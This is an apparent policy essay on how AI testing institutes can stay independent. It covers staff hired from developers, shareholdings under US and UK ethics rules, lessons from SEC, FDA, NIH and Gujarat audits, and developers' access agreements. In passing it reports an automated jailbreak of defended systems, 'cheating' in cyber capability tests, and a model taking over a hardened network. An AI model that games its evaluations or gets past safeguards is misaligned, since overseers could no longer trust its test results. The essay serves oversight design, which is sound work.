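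For AI, the only evidence is individual stories. *Why I joined AISI* recounts how Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the UK institute's chief scientist. A later post, *Reflections on AISI*, announces Irving's return to the San Francisco area for family reasons, to start a non-profit research organisation. The move to a non-profit is reassuring, but a young engineer may not have the same options as a scientist who can raise money for a new organisation.

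Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that AI companies were also hiring from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. People with that background are useful to testing institutes too, so the competition for staff, and the conflicts of interest it creates, extend beyond machine-learning researchers.

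An institute could fill the gap without naming anyone by publishing how many of its technical staff had worked for a frontier developer in the past five years, how many departing staff had joined one, and how many of those had tested that company's models in their last year at the institute. If it also kept a private record of who worked on which test, a researcher could repeat the patent study for AI, though an institute with a hundred staff would take many years to produce enough cases.

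### Could an institute manage without people from industry?

Defenders of the revolving door usually argue that an institute without industry experience could not test the models at all. This is close to true for some of the work. Few people outside the companies have had much practice at elicitation, and a tester without that practice will miss dangerous abilities, however independent they are. In the SEC study, even the teams with conflicts of interest caught some of the errors, and a team that doesn't know what to look for might catch fewer.

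The argument is weaker for other jobs. Professional attackers, Windows network engineers, biologists and statisticians can learn their trade without working for OpenAI. An institute could recruit most of them elsewhere and hire from industry only for the posts that need that experience.

The SEC's experience also suggests a safer way to use people from industry. Since 76 per cent of reviewers were connected to a Big Four firm, many of those on teams with no connection to the auditor must have come from one of its rivals. Those teams still caught about twice as many errors as the connected teams. A testing institute could likewise assign its former OpenAI staff to Google's models and its former Google staff to OpenAI's.

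Keeping evaluators off their former employers' models can deprive a test of much of the expertise it needs. Suppose ten people at an institute know how to get the best performance out of a model, and four of them came from OpenAI. Excluding those four from tests of OpenAI's models removes 40 per cent of the relevant skill, and the people who know those models best, from a test that may last only four days. The four could still explain to colleagues how the company builds its safeguards, provided that somebody else decides what to test and when to stop. A small institute with only two such experts, both from the same company, has no good way to keep them off that company's models.

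Waiting for loyalty to fade won't work either. The bias among SEC reviewers was strongest for three to five years, but the UK institute appoints many of its senior engineers for only two years. Most of them will leave before any bias fades, and by the time it did, their knowledge of how the company works would be out of date.

Better checking looks more promising than longer bans for limiting leniency towards future employers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested both in a simulation of federal regulators. Extending the one-year limit to two years cut leniency by only 0.5 per cent, partly because staff could still hold their pay below the threshold. Removing the limit raised leniency by 1.7 per cent, or by almost 3 per cent in the version that Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* describes. Doubling the chance that the agency catches and reprimands a lenient official cut leniency by half,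 but it also reduced the number of people willing to work in government by 4.1 per cent. The simulated jobs are very different from AI evaluation, so only the relative sizes of these effects are likely to be useful for AI.

Kempf's results also support narrow restrictions. Barring analysts from joining a bank whose deals they had recently rated would target the favours without removing the incentive that made analysts more accurate, as a broad ban on joining banks would. The equivalent rule for AI would let testers join any developer except one whose model they had just examined. But a tester who had worked on every major model would then have no developer left to join, and candidates who foresaw this might well turn the job down.

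Checking officials' work has fewer drawbacks. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests in which a model appeared harmless, with more time and different instructions. Scorers could review test records without being told which company made the model, although the model's style will sometimes reveal it. If the second team regularly found abilities that the first had missed, the institute would learn that its tests were too weak, whether because of loyalty to industry, hope of a job there or haste.

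## How do conflict-of-interest rules treat AI researchers who hold company shares?

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, so a researcher who joins a testing institute may own part of a company whose models the institute tests. A shareholding is easy to find and value, and American law treats it much more strictly than loyalty to a former employer, which is hard to prove.

### The American rules

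The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* describes the American approach as the "three-D" method: disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. Officials report what they own, stay out of matters that affect it, or sell it.

The main rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars federal employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. It also applies when the matter would affect the finances of the employee's spouse, minor child, or outside employer, or of a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A tester who opens job talks with OpenAI must therefore stop testing its models.

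A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group of them. A test of one developer's model almost certainly qualifies, while a broad discussion of AI and jobs does not. The effect on the company can be small. FEDweek reports that the Office of Government Ethics told agencies to keep shareholders out of matters affecting their company even when the share price is unlikely to move.

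Employees with a conflict have three main options. The simplest is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. They can also sell the shares or ask their agency for a waiver. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable. Employees who have to sell can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax if they obtain it before the sale and put the proceeds into permitted investments, such as diversified funds. Special government employees, who are part-time or short-term appointees, can't get one.

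Section 207 permanently bars people who leave government from representing anyone else before it on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part while there. Someone who tested an OpenAI model could go to work for OpenAI, but could never argue with the US centre about that test on the company's behalf. Employers may read the rule more broadly. LawAI notes that MIT's lawyers tell staff who advise the government that they can't work on the same matter at all when they return.

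### A researcher with $1.8 million in shares

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for the US centre in December 2026 with 10,000 vested shares and 10,000 unvested restricted stock units, which become shares on future dates if the holder still works for the company. At the 20 November closing price of $88.30, each holding is worth $883,000. That is close to a year's share awards for an average Anthropic employee at the company's third-quarter rate.

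The researcher forfeits the unvested units by resigning. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains that units create a conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even before they vest, but that the conflict ends when the employee forfeits them. The researcher therefore loses this $883,000 because of Anthropic's ordinary terms of employment, not the ethics rules, and would also lose it by moving to a university.

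Anthropic could reduce the loss by letting the units vest early. But if it has no existing policy or practice of doing this for other departing employees, a payment of more than $10,000 may require the researcher to stay out of matters involving Anthropic for two years, the full length of a two-year post. Early vesting after the researcher has joined the government may also violate section 209, which bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work.

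The conflict comes from the vested shares. When the company is a party to a matter, the usual exemption covers listed shares worth up to $15,000, or 169 shares at this price. The researcher would have to sell the other 9,831 or get a waiver to test Anthropic's models. If the shares were worth $20 each when the researcher received them, selling all 10,000 would produce a gain of $683,000. At the top federal rate of 20 per cent, a certificate of divestiture could defer up to about $137,000 of tax on that gain. It would defer much less for someone who received shares recently and has already paid income tax on most of their value.

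A former Anthropic researcher who sells all their shares may still have to wait before evaluating the company's models. For a year after leaving a company, federal employees should stay out of matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The agency might well authorise someone with rare skills. But if loyalty to a former employer lasts as long as it did among the SEC's accountants, a year is probably too short.

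| Choice | Vested shares | Unvested units | Anthropic's models | Rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign and sell | Sell all but about 169 | Forfeited | After a year, or sooner if authorised | Yes |
| Resign and keep the shares | Keep all | Forfeited | No, without a waiver | Probably |
| Take unpaid leave | Keep all | May keep vesting | No, throughout the appointment | Probably |

The table's entry is "probably" because a test of OpenAI's model could also affect Anthropic, which might gain customers if the test delayed a launch. An ethics lawyer would have to decide whether that effect was direct and predictable enough for section 208 to apply. Building a cyber range for use on every company's models is safer, but the researcher still couldn't run it on Anthropic's. A researcher who kept Anthropic shares could still do much of an institute's work.

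### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its former staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They also couldn't use the exemption for small holdings, which applies only to listed shares, so recusal was often the only practical choice.

The flotation gives their shares a market price and a way to sell them, but most holders can't sell everything yet. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that these sales were capped at 10 per cent of the group's restricted holdings. If the cap applied equally to everyone, our researcher could have sold 1,000 shares at first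 and would still hold $794,700 worth. More shares become available for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, a larger batch follows the annual results, and the rest become available over the next year.

The delay matters little for someone who has just left Anthropic, because the one-year impartiality rule already keeps them from working on its models. It matters more for people who left over a year ago and already work at an institute. They now have a realistic prospect of selling their shares within months, which weakens the argument for giving them a waiver.

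Waiting to sell is also risky for them. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 within days, so 10,000 shares lost $232,000. A tester who holds shares has an obvious financial interest in how the market receives the institute's next report on Anthropic. Now that the company is listed, a tester who sells after seeing an unpublished result could also break insider-trading law. An institute could reduce that risk by having staff commit to a selling schedule before they see any results.

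### Staying on a company's books

In March 2026 the Justice Department approved an arrangement that would let some recruits keep their unvested stock units. The US Tech Force wanted managers from partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to take one or two years of unpaid leave while their units kept vesting. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the continued vesting need not count as outside pay for government work, because the company had awarded the units for ordinary reasons before government service was being considered.

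The opinion assumes a large, listed company with standard share awards and does not address start-ups. It advises companies to make any discretionary awards before deciding whom to nominate, since a generous grant around that time could look like payment for joining the government. It also assumes that recruits will stay out of every matter affecting their company. Anthropic's flotation makes it more like the companies the opinion describes, but a tester on leave from Anthropic would still be its employee, and section 208 would bar them from testing its models even if they owned no shares.

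Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that section 208 is "where the danger is", because recruits might advise the government on AI while holding AI shares (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). He said he would have refused such an arrangement: "I am not going to have an ethics lawyer have to babysit you." Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government had pushed out technologists and was now replacing them with people who might still be beholden to a company.

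The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) replied that the opinion gives much-needed clarity and will help it recruit. It also argues that shares earned in earlier years, vesting on their original terms, are not payment for government work. That is a good answer on section 209, but Painter's objection concerns section 208, where compliance depends on recusal. Recusal is manageable for someone modernising a benefits system, but much more disruptive at a testing institute.

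### The British rules

Britain handles civil servants' shareholdings mainly through their terms of employment. Under the Civil Service Management Code, they must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and follow their department's instructions on keeping, managing or selling them. The code sets no threshold like the American $15,000, and British officials seem to have no equivalent of the tax deferral. Our researcher would lose the unvested units on resigning and would have to negotiate over the rest. Departments' discretion helps a small institute keep scarce specialists, but outsiders can't easily tell how strictly departments have used it.

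The British rules on jobs taken after leaving government cover more than the American ones, because they apply to the job itself and not only to lobbying the old department. A department can impose a waiting period or limit what a former official does for the new employer. The Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* (2025) applies the rules for two years to the senior civil service and normally for one year to more junior staff. Junior leavers generally need to submit an application only if the new job raises specific concerns, such as past dealings with the employer or access to a competitor's commercial secrets. Someone who has tested several companies' models and then joins one of those companies would very likely need to submit one.

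According to the Cabinet Office, top officials must submit an application for any new job they take within two years of leaving government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025. Applications from civil servants now go to the Civil Service Commission, as *ACOBA's closure* (2025) explains. The Commission promised in *Advising on exits* (2025) to publish its advice once a senior official takes up or announces a job, and to audit from 2026 how departments handle more junior cases.

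For AI testing, the audits matter more than the published advice. Most of the UK institute's engineers are probably below the senior civil service, so their own department decides whether they can join a developer. That department also wants the institute to be an attractive place to work.

### Do financial ties change judgement?

The closest evidence on how financial ties affect expert judgement comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Committees of outside experts advise the FDA on whether to approve drugs, and many members have financial ties to the drug industry. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, distinguishing members with ties only to the company seeking approval from those who also had ties to its competitors.

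Members with ties only to that company had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If 60 per cent of members with no ties voted for the company, about 69 per cent of those with ties only to it would do so. Members who sat on an advisory board only for that company had 4.97 times the odds, which would mean about 88 per cent voting in its favour on the same assumption. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

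*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) found that committee members who owned shares only in the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour. Two earlier, smaller studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes.

The evidence that ties to several companies cancel out is weak. A rough calculation from the study's significance levels suggests that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. The advisory-board result is much stronger, though companies may choose advisers who already think well of their drugs. The study also can't include experts whose conflicts were serious enough to keep them off the committee, so it may understate the effect such ties would have without any rules.

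*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* gives a more sceptical account of the same committees. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their finances did. This may be because the most experienced experts, whom companies most want to hire, are harder to impress.

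A former Anthropic employee who still owns its shares has a financial tie to only one AI developer, the kind of tie that worried Pham-Kanter. Requiring them to buy shares in OpenAI's backers as well would be a poor remedy, because a frightening test result for one AI model could bring new rules for every developer, and a tester with shares across the industry would have a reason to play it down. Drug approval is different because approving one company's drug may hurt its rivals, so a committee member who owns shares in all of them has mixed incentives.

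### What happened when NIH got strict

In February 2005, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned paid consulting for industry and told many staff to sell their drug and biotechnology shares. Newspapers had reported that some of its scientists were taking large consulting fees from drug companies.

Staff objected at once. *NIH's new ethics reform stirs up trouble in house* reported that the Assembly of Scientists, which represented NIH's own researchers, accepted the need for conflict rules but said that these went too far. James Battey, who ran one of the agency's institutes, announced plans to leave because of the rules on shares. David Schwartz, who was about to take over another institute, delayed the move.

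In August, NIH relaxed the limits on shares but kept the consulting ban. Senior employees had to sell only the part of a holding above $15,000 in any one affected organisation, according to *The challenge for NIH ethics policies*. With approval, staff could still do some paid academic work, such as teaching and writing textbooks (SSTI's *Ban on Outside Consulting with Industry Remains in Force* lists the exceptions). Battey stayed at NIH. Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen told MDedge that the changes had weakened the policy and that allowing paid academic work left loopholes because the money often came from industry.

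The NIH's rules reduced its scientists' ties with industry. In surveys, the share of scientists reporting any relationship with a company fell from 51.8 to 33.2 per cent, and the share who consulted for one fell from 33.1 to 7.8 per cent. The scientists published about as much as before, at 5.3 papers a year. But 80 per cent thought the rules were too restrictive, 77 per cent thought they hindered the agency's mission, and only 45 per cent believed they had improved public trust.

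The effect on departures is much less clear. In a 2006 survey, nearly 40 per cent of NIH's hands-on researchers said they were looking for other jobs, or considering it, because of the rules. Saying this did not commit them to leaving, and people who dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its harm. A large exodus would probably have shown up in the agency's research output, but surveys of the scientists who stayed can't show who left or who the agency failed to recruit.

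NIH's experience suggests that a testing institute could ban consulting for AI developers without much damage to its work. A rule on shares is more likely to deter recruits. Battey and Schwartz both hesitated over one, and AI researchers usually have far more money at stake.

### Foundations, investors and advisers

Section 208 covers an official's employer but not the employer's funders. This leaves a gap for staff on loan from universities and non-profits, whose home institutions may depend on donors with AI investments.

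The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces links between White House staffing and an Anthropic investor. Jason Matheny, a White House official, brought in Benjamin Buchanan on loan from a Georgetown University research centre that got almost all of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

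Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that fellows on such loans might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university, so the foundation was not paying for his White House work.

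The evidence of improper influence is weak. Buchanan says that keeping the United States ahead of China in AI has been a career-long aim, and the Anthropic letter that the Examiner cites dates from 2025, years after Buchanan joined the White House. Donors also often fund people who already agree with them. Cruz's broader point is stronger, because a foundation that pays for many fellows can change which views are common in government without telling any fellow what to think.

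In 2025 Moskovitz moved the Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This removes most of the personal profit, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Advisers can have much more direct interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. He sold some investments and received waivers for others after White House lawyers judged them too small a part of his wealth to affect his work. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics called the role a plain conflict of interest. A spokeswoman for Sacks said that claim was false and that government service had cost him money. Waivers that compare a holding with the adviser's total wealth favor the very rich, since a stake worth millions can count as minor.

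The FDA has similarly paid less attention to patient and consumer members whose organisations take money from drug companies than to its scientific members, as Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. A testing institute could avoid this mistake by asking everyone who works on its tests, including advisers and people on loan, who funds their salary and whether that funder owns shares in a developer. It should also ask contractors, since the federal rules on personal conflicts generally don't apply to them, according to LawAI.

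## Can a tester stay independent when companies supply its access or its money?

A testing institute can depend on AI companies even if none of its staff own shares in them. Companies could pay for the tests, as they pay the accountants who audit their books. In Britain and the United States, companies generally decide whether the institute gets access to a model before release. They also hold information that testers need to interpret a result, such as how the model was trained and which safeguards were running during the test.

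Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so the institutes depend on developers for access and information but not for money. The best evidence on independence is about money, but it still applies because a tester who needs a company's models has much the same reason to please it as one who needs its fees. It is also relevant because some American states are creating a role for private AI auditors, whom developers may end up paying directly.

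### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

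Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
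- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per factory and the most accurate half got 52,500.

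Under the old rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The engineers repeated readings at factories under the old rules and found that 29 per cent of audits wrongly put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones.

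Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, which implies a false-pass rate of about 6 per cent. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

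Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at the factories that neither chose nor paid them. The false reports therefore came largely from the arrangement, and the regulator did not need to find more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where there are few testers to choose from.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors can take the higher pay and still report inaccurately. Rechecks help less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win business, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. They also have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for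 accuracy itself helped.

Two years may be too short for factories to find ways of influencing auditors they hadn't chosen. Pollution readings are also easier to check than AI tests. A second engineer with the same equipment should get a similar reading, but a second tester who can't get a model to show a dangerous ability may have used worse prompts.

### The fees behind American drug reviews

American drug companies pay for most of the government's reviews of their drugs, but they can't choose the reviewer or negotiate the price. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge them fees. In the 2025 financial year, fees covered 77 per cent of the cost of these reviews, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 2008 they covered about half.

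The FDA also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco. Fees from all these industries funded nearly half of its total spending in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

The FDA pools the fees, so a company's payment doesn't go to the people reviewing its drug. A formula in the law sets each year's target for total fee revenue. Dividing the 2025 totals by the number of payers gives about $4.3 million for a full application, due on submission, and about $400,000 a year for each approved product. The annual fees are meant to raise 80 per cent of the revenue, but the FDA gains little by approving one more drug, because that mainly spreads the same total over more products. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews, so fees can't replace public funding altogether.

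This arrangement gives a single company little financial influence over its reviewer. The industry as a whole has more, because the fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA discusses its renewal with industry representatives. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that at a February 2026 meeting, industry representatives questioned why the FDA had spent more fee money on payroll in a year when it cut staff.

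In return for the original fees, the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide most applications within ten months and those for especially valuable drugs within six. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked in the New England Journal of Medicine whether these deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given the FDA's strongest warning label.

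The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own data had left out many more. The table gives the original and corrected figures, from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

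| Version | Severe problems, approved near a deadline | Severe problems, other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993–2005 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, 1993–2005 | 15% | 5% |
| Corrected and extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The corrected comparison for 1993–2005 covers 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others, and its result depends on about 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11 and 7 per cent, a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance. Some drugs may be in the wrong group, because the two sides seem to have defined "near a deadline" differently. A senior FDA official said that the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline, whereas Carpenter counted 88 out of 314.

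In a follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspected that the FDA was rushing the last stage of a review, when it settles a drug's warnings and plans how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained errors and that the link was not statistically significant in cleaned data. They also said it ignored obvious alternative explanations, such as that difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more problems anyway. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral, and the question remains open.

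If the FDA's deadlines did cause harm, it came from a condition attached to the companies' money, not from reviewers trying to please the companies. An AI institute can accept a similar deadline without taking any money. The UK institute had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before the model launched, far less than the FDA's ten months.

### What developers have agreed to

The US centre signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the centre examine major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. MeriTalk reported that the centre also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

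In May 2026 the centre added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements support testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

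Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, but they commit the companies to very little. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, and lists what the collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* is more specific, giving the UK institute priority technical access to frontier models for 36 months, but it isn't binding either. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had also signed a separate memorandum with the institute on safety research.

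These memoranda also cover matters unrelated to testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* includes help for British start-ups and the supply chain for the country's AI infrastructure. A minister who hopes for investment from Anthropic has a reason to avoid a quarrel with it over a test, even if the institute's staff don't.

The full American agreements do not appear to be public. The British memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements, which could contain stricter terms on confidentiality. This leaves large gaps in what outsiders know:

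| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Models | Major new models before and after release (US); priority access to Google DeepMind's frontier models (UK) |
| Time allowed | No published minimum; four days before launch for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently give the US centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed; the UK institute had GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off |
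| Publication | No published rule on who decides |
| Ending the arrangement | The British memoranda don't bind either side; no published American terms |

The lack of a rule on publication matters most. If a developer can veto a report, or delay it until the model is obsolete, the public may hear mainly about the tests that went well. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2026 renegotiation made the American terms on publication stricter or looser.

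Information is harder to cover in an agreement because testers may not know what they are missing. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list what an evaluator might need beyond the model, including training data, records of versions and settings, earlier test results and interviews with the developer's staff. They note that developers have limited outside evaluators' access to such details. Government testers have sometimes had more access. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems in 2025 so that the institutes could attack the safeguards.

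### Does voluntary access make testers soft?

A company may withhold its next model from an institute that publishes a damaging report, and the institute's staff can understand this without anyone making a threat.

The UK institute has nevertheless published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. Its automated jailbreak of February 2026 defeated the best-defended systems, presumably including some whose makers give it early access. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network is weaker evidence of independence, because that result also helps promote the model.

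These reports disprove the simplest version of the argument, that an institute never publishes bad news. They don't show whether an institute softened its wording or chose not to investigate something awkward. The institute's account of GPT-6.2 Astra also came out two weeks after the launch, so OpenAI had time to act on it, but customers could buy the model before they had any warning.

A fair test of whether an institute goes easy on developers that give it early access would compare its reports on them with its reports on developers that don't. The US centre has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which found that its models lagged behind American ones and were easier to manipulate. The centre could download the models, so it needed nothing from the company. But the comparison wouldn't settle much in this case, because the US government also regards China as a rival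 and so has other reasons to publish bad news about a Chinese model.

Developers have refused tests. Anthropic declined to submit a model to the UK institute in September 2026, as Kelly reported. Whatever the reason, staff who have seen a company refuse once know that it can refuse again. It is harder to find out how often developers have cut a government test short or blocked publication of a finding, because an institute that promised confidentiality would probably not disclose the dispute either. The problems are more visible among private evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of very short deadlines and tensions over who may publish results.

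An institute also has reasons to stand firm with developers. They benefit from its tests, which find flaws in their safeguards at no charge, and a good report from a credible tester helps reassure their customers. A developer that refuses testing can look as if it is hiding something, and may encourage the government to make testing compulsory. Voluntary access is probably more dependable when the alternative is a law. The agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the White House was considering whether to require clearance for new models.

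If a developer refuses to give an institute early access to a model, the institute can still buy access after release, like any other customer, and test it then. But it can't warn anyone of what it finds before the release, and it usually has to test with the safeguards on. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, the institute can't buy access at all.

Developers can also choose among testers, much as Gujarat's factories could. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, could also take over its hardened network, but Irregular, the private testing company, gave that older model a milder assessment. The two testers may well have disagreed honestly about what "hardened" means, but a developer with several testers can invite back the one whose definitions it prefers. Even a public institute, which has no fee at stake, loses influence if it isn't invited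 back.

Helping developers creates a subtler threat to independence. The UK AI Security Institute's work on safeguards is meant to inform governments and help companies strengthen their systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The advice makes models safer and gives companies a reason to keep giving the institute access to them. But testers who helped design a safeguard may be slow to see its flaws. Partly for this reason, American law restricts the other services that accountants can sell to companies they audit. An institute could have one team advise a developer and another attack the resulting safeguards.

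### A right of access

A legal right of access would help the British and American institutes most, because it would remove the threat of refusal. The European AI Office already has legal powers to obtain information and models. The law would have to specify how many days testers get, which version they receive and whether its safeguards are off. Otherwise a developer could comply by handing over a model the night before launch with its safeguards still on.

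Even a strong right to information won't produce what the other side can't or won't find. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditors asked the unemployment agency for data on an automated system. The auditors had authority over the agency, but the agency relied on the contractor that built and understood the system to answer such requests. The agency failed to provide complete and timely data.

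Kalkar and colleagues propose several ways to stop a company from gaining by withholding what evaluators need. Evaluators would list their requirements before testing starts, and a neutral arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes. A company that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, as online platforms do when they object to researchers' data requests under the EU's Digital Services Act. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This last rule seems especially useful, because a developer that wanted a favorable report would have to provide enough evidence to support one.

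A developer's engineers now sometimes help testers get the best out of a model, but if the law compelled companies to grant access, they might provide only what it required. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer access, with independent evaluators working inside each company with "employee-like" privileges. This does not go as far as American aviation, where manufacturers' own employees certify parts of aircraft. It could give evaluators much more information, but they would work in the developer's offices, on its terms, among people they might come to see as colleagues.

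### Levies and random assignment

A levy set by law would do less for independence, since neither the British nor the American institute relies on company money now. It would mainly protect an institute from budget cuts. The levy would be small for the companies, since $100 million a year is about 1.5 per cent of what Anthropic alone was spending on its staff in late 2026.

The FDA collects annual drug fees on 2,781 products, whereas an AI levy might fall on only five or six developers. Each would pay a large share, and so have a lot of influence whenever the levy came up for renewal. Congress could avoid those renewals by making the levy permanent. It has done this for many of the FDA's other fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Tobacco companies pay the entire $688 million cost of the FDA's tobacco programme through a permanent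 fee.

Random assignment makes little sense for a country with only one state institute, but it could work well for private auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. Auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law names no body to approve them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

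Licensing alone is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat's regulator had certified all the auditors in the experiment, yet under the old rules 29 per cent of audits contained a false pass. Under a stronger law, a public body would assign auditors by lot and pay them enough from a levy to cover proper testing. The pool of auditors would be small at first, because few people are qualified and many of them know the developers' staff well. With only three or four capable firms, a conflict at one would shrink the pool noticeably.

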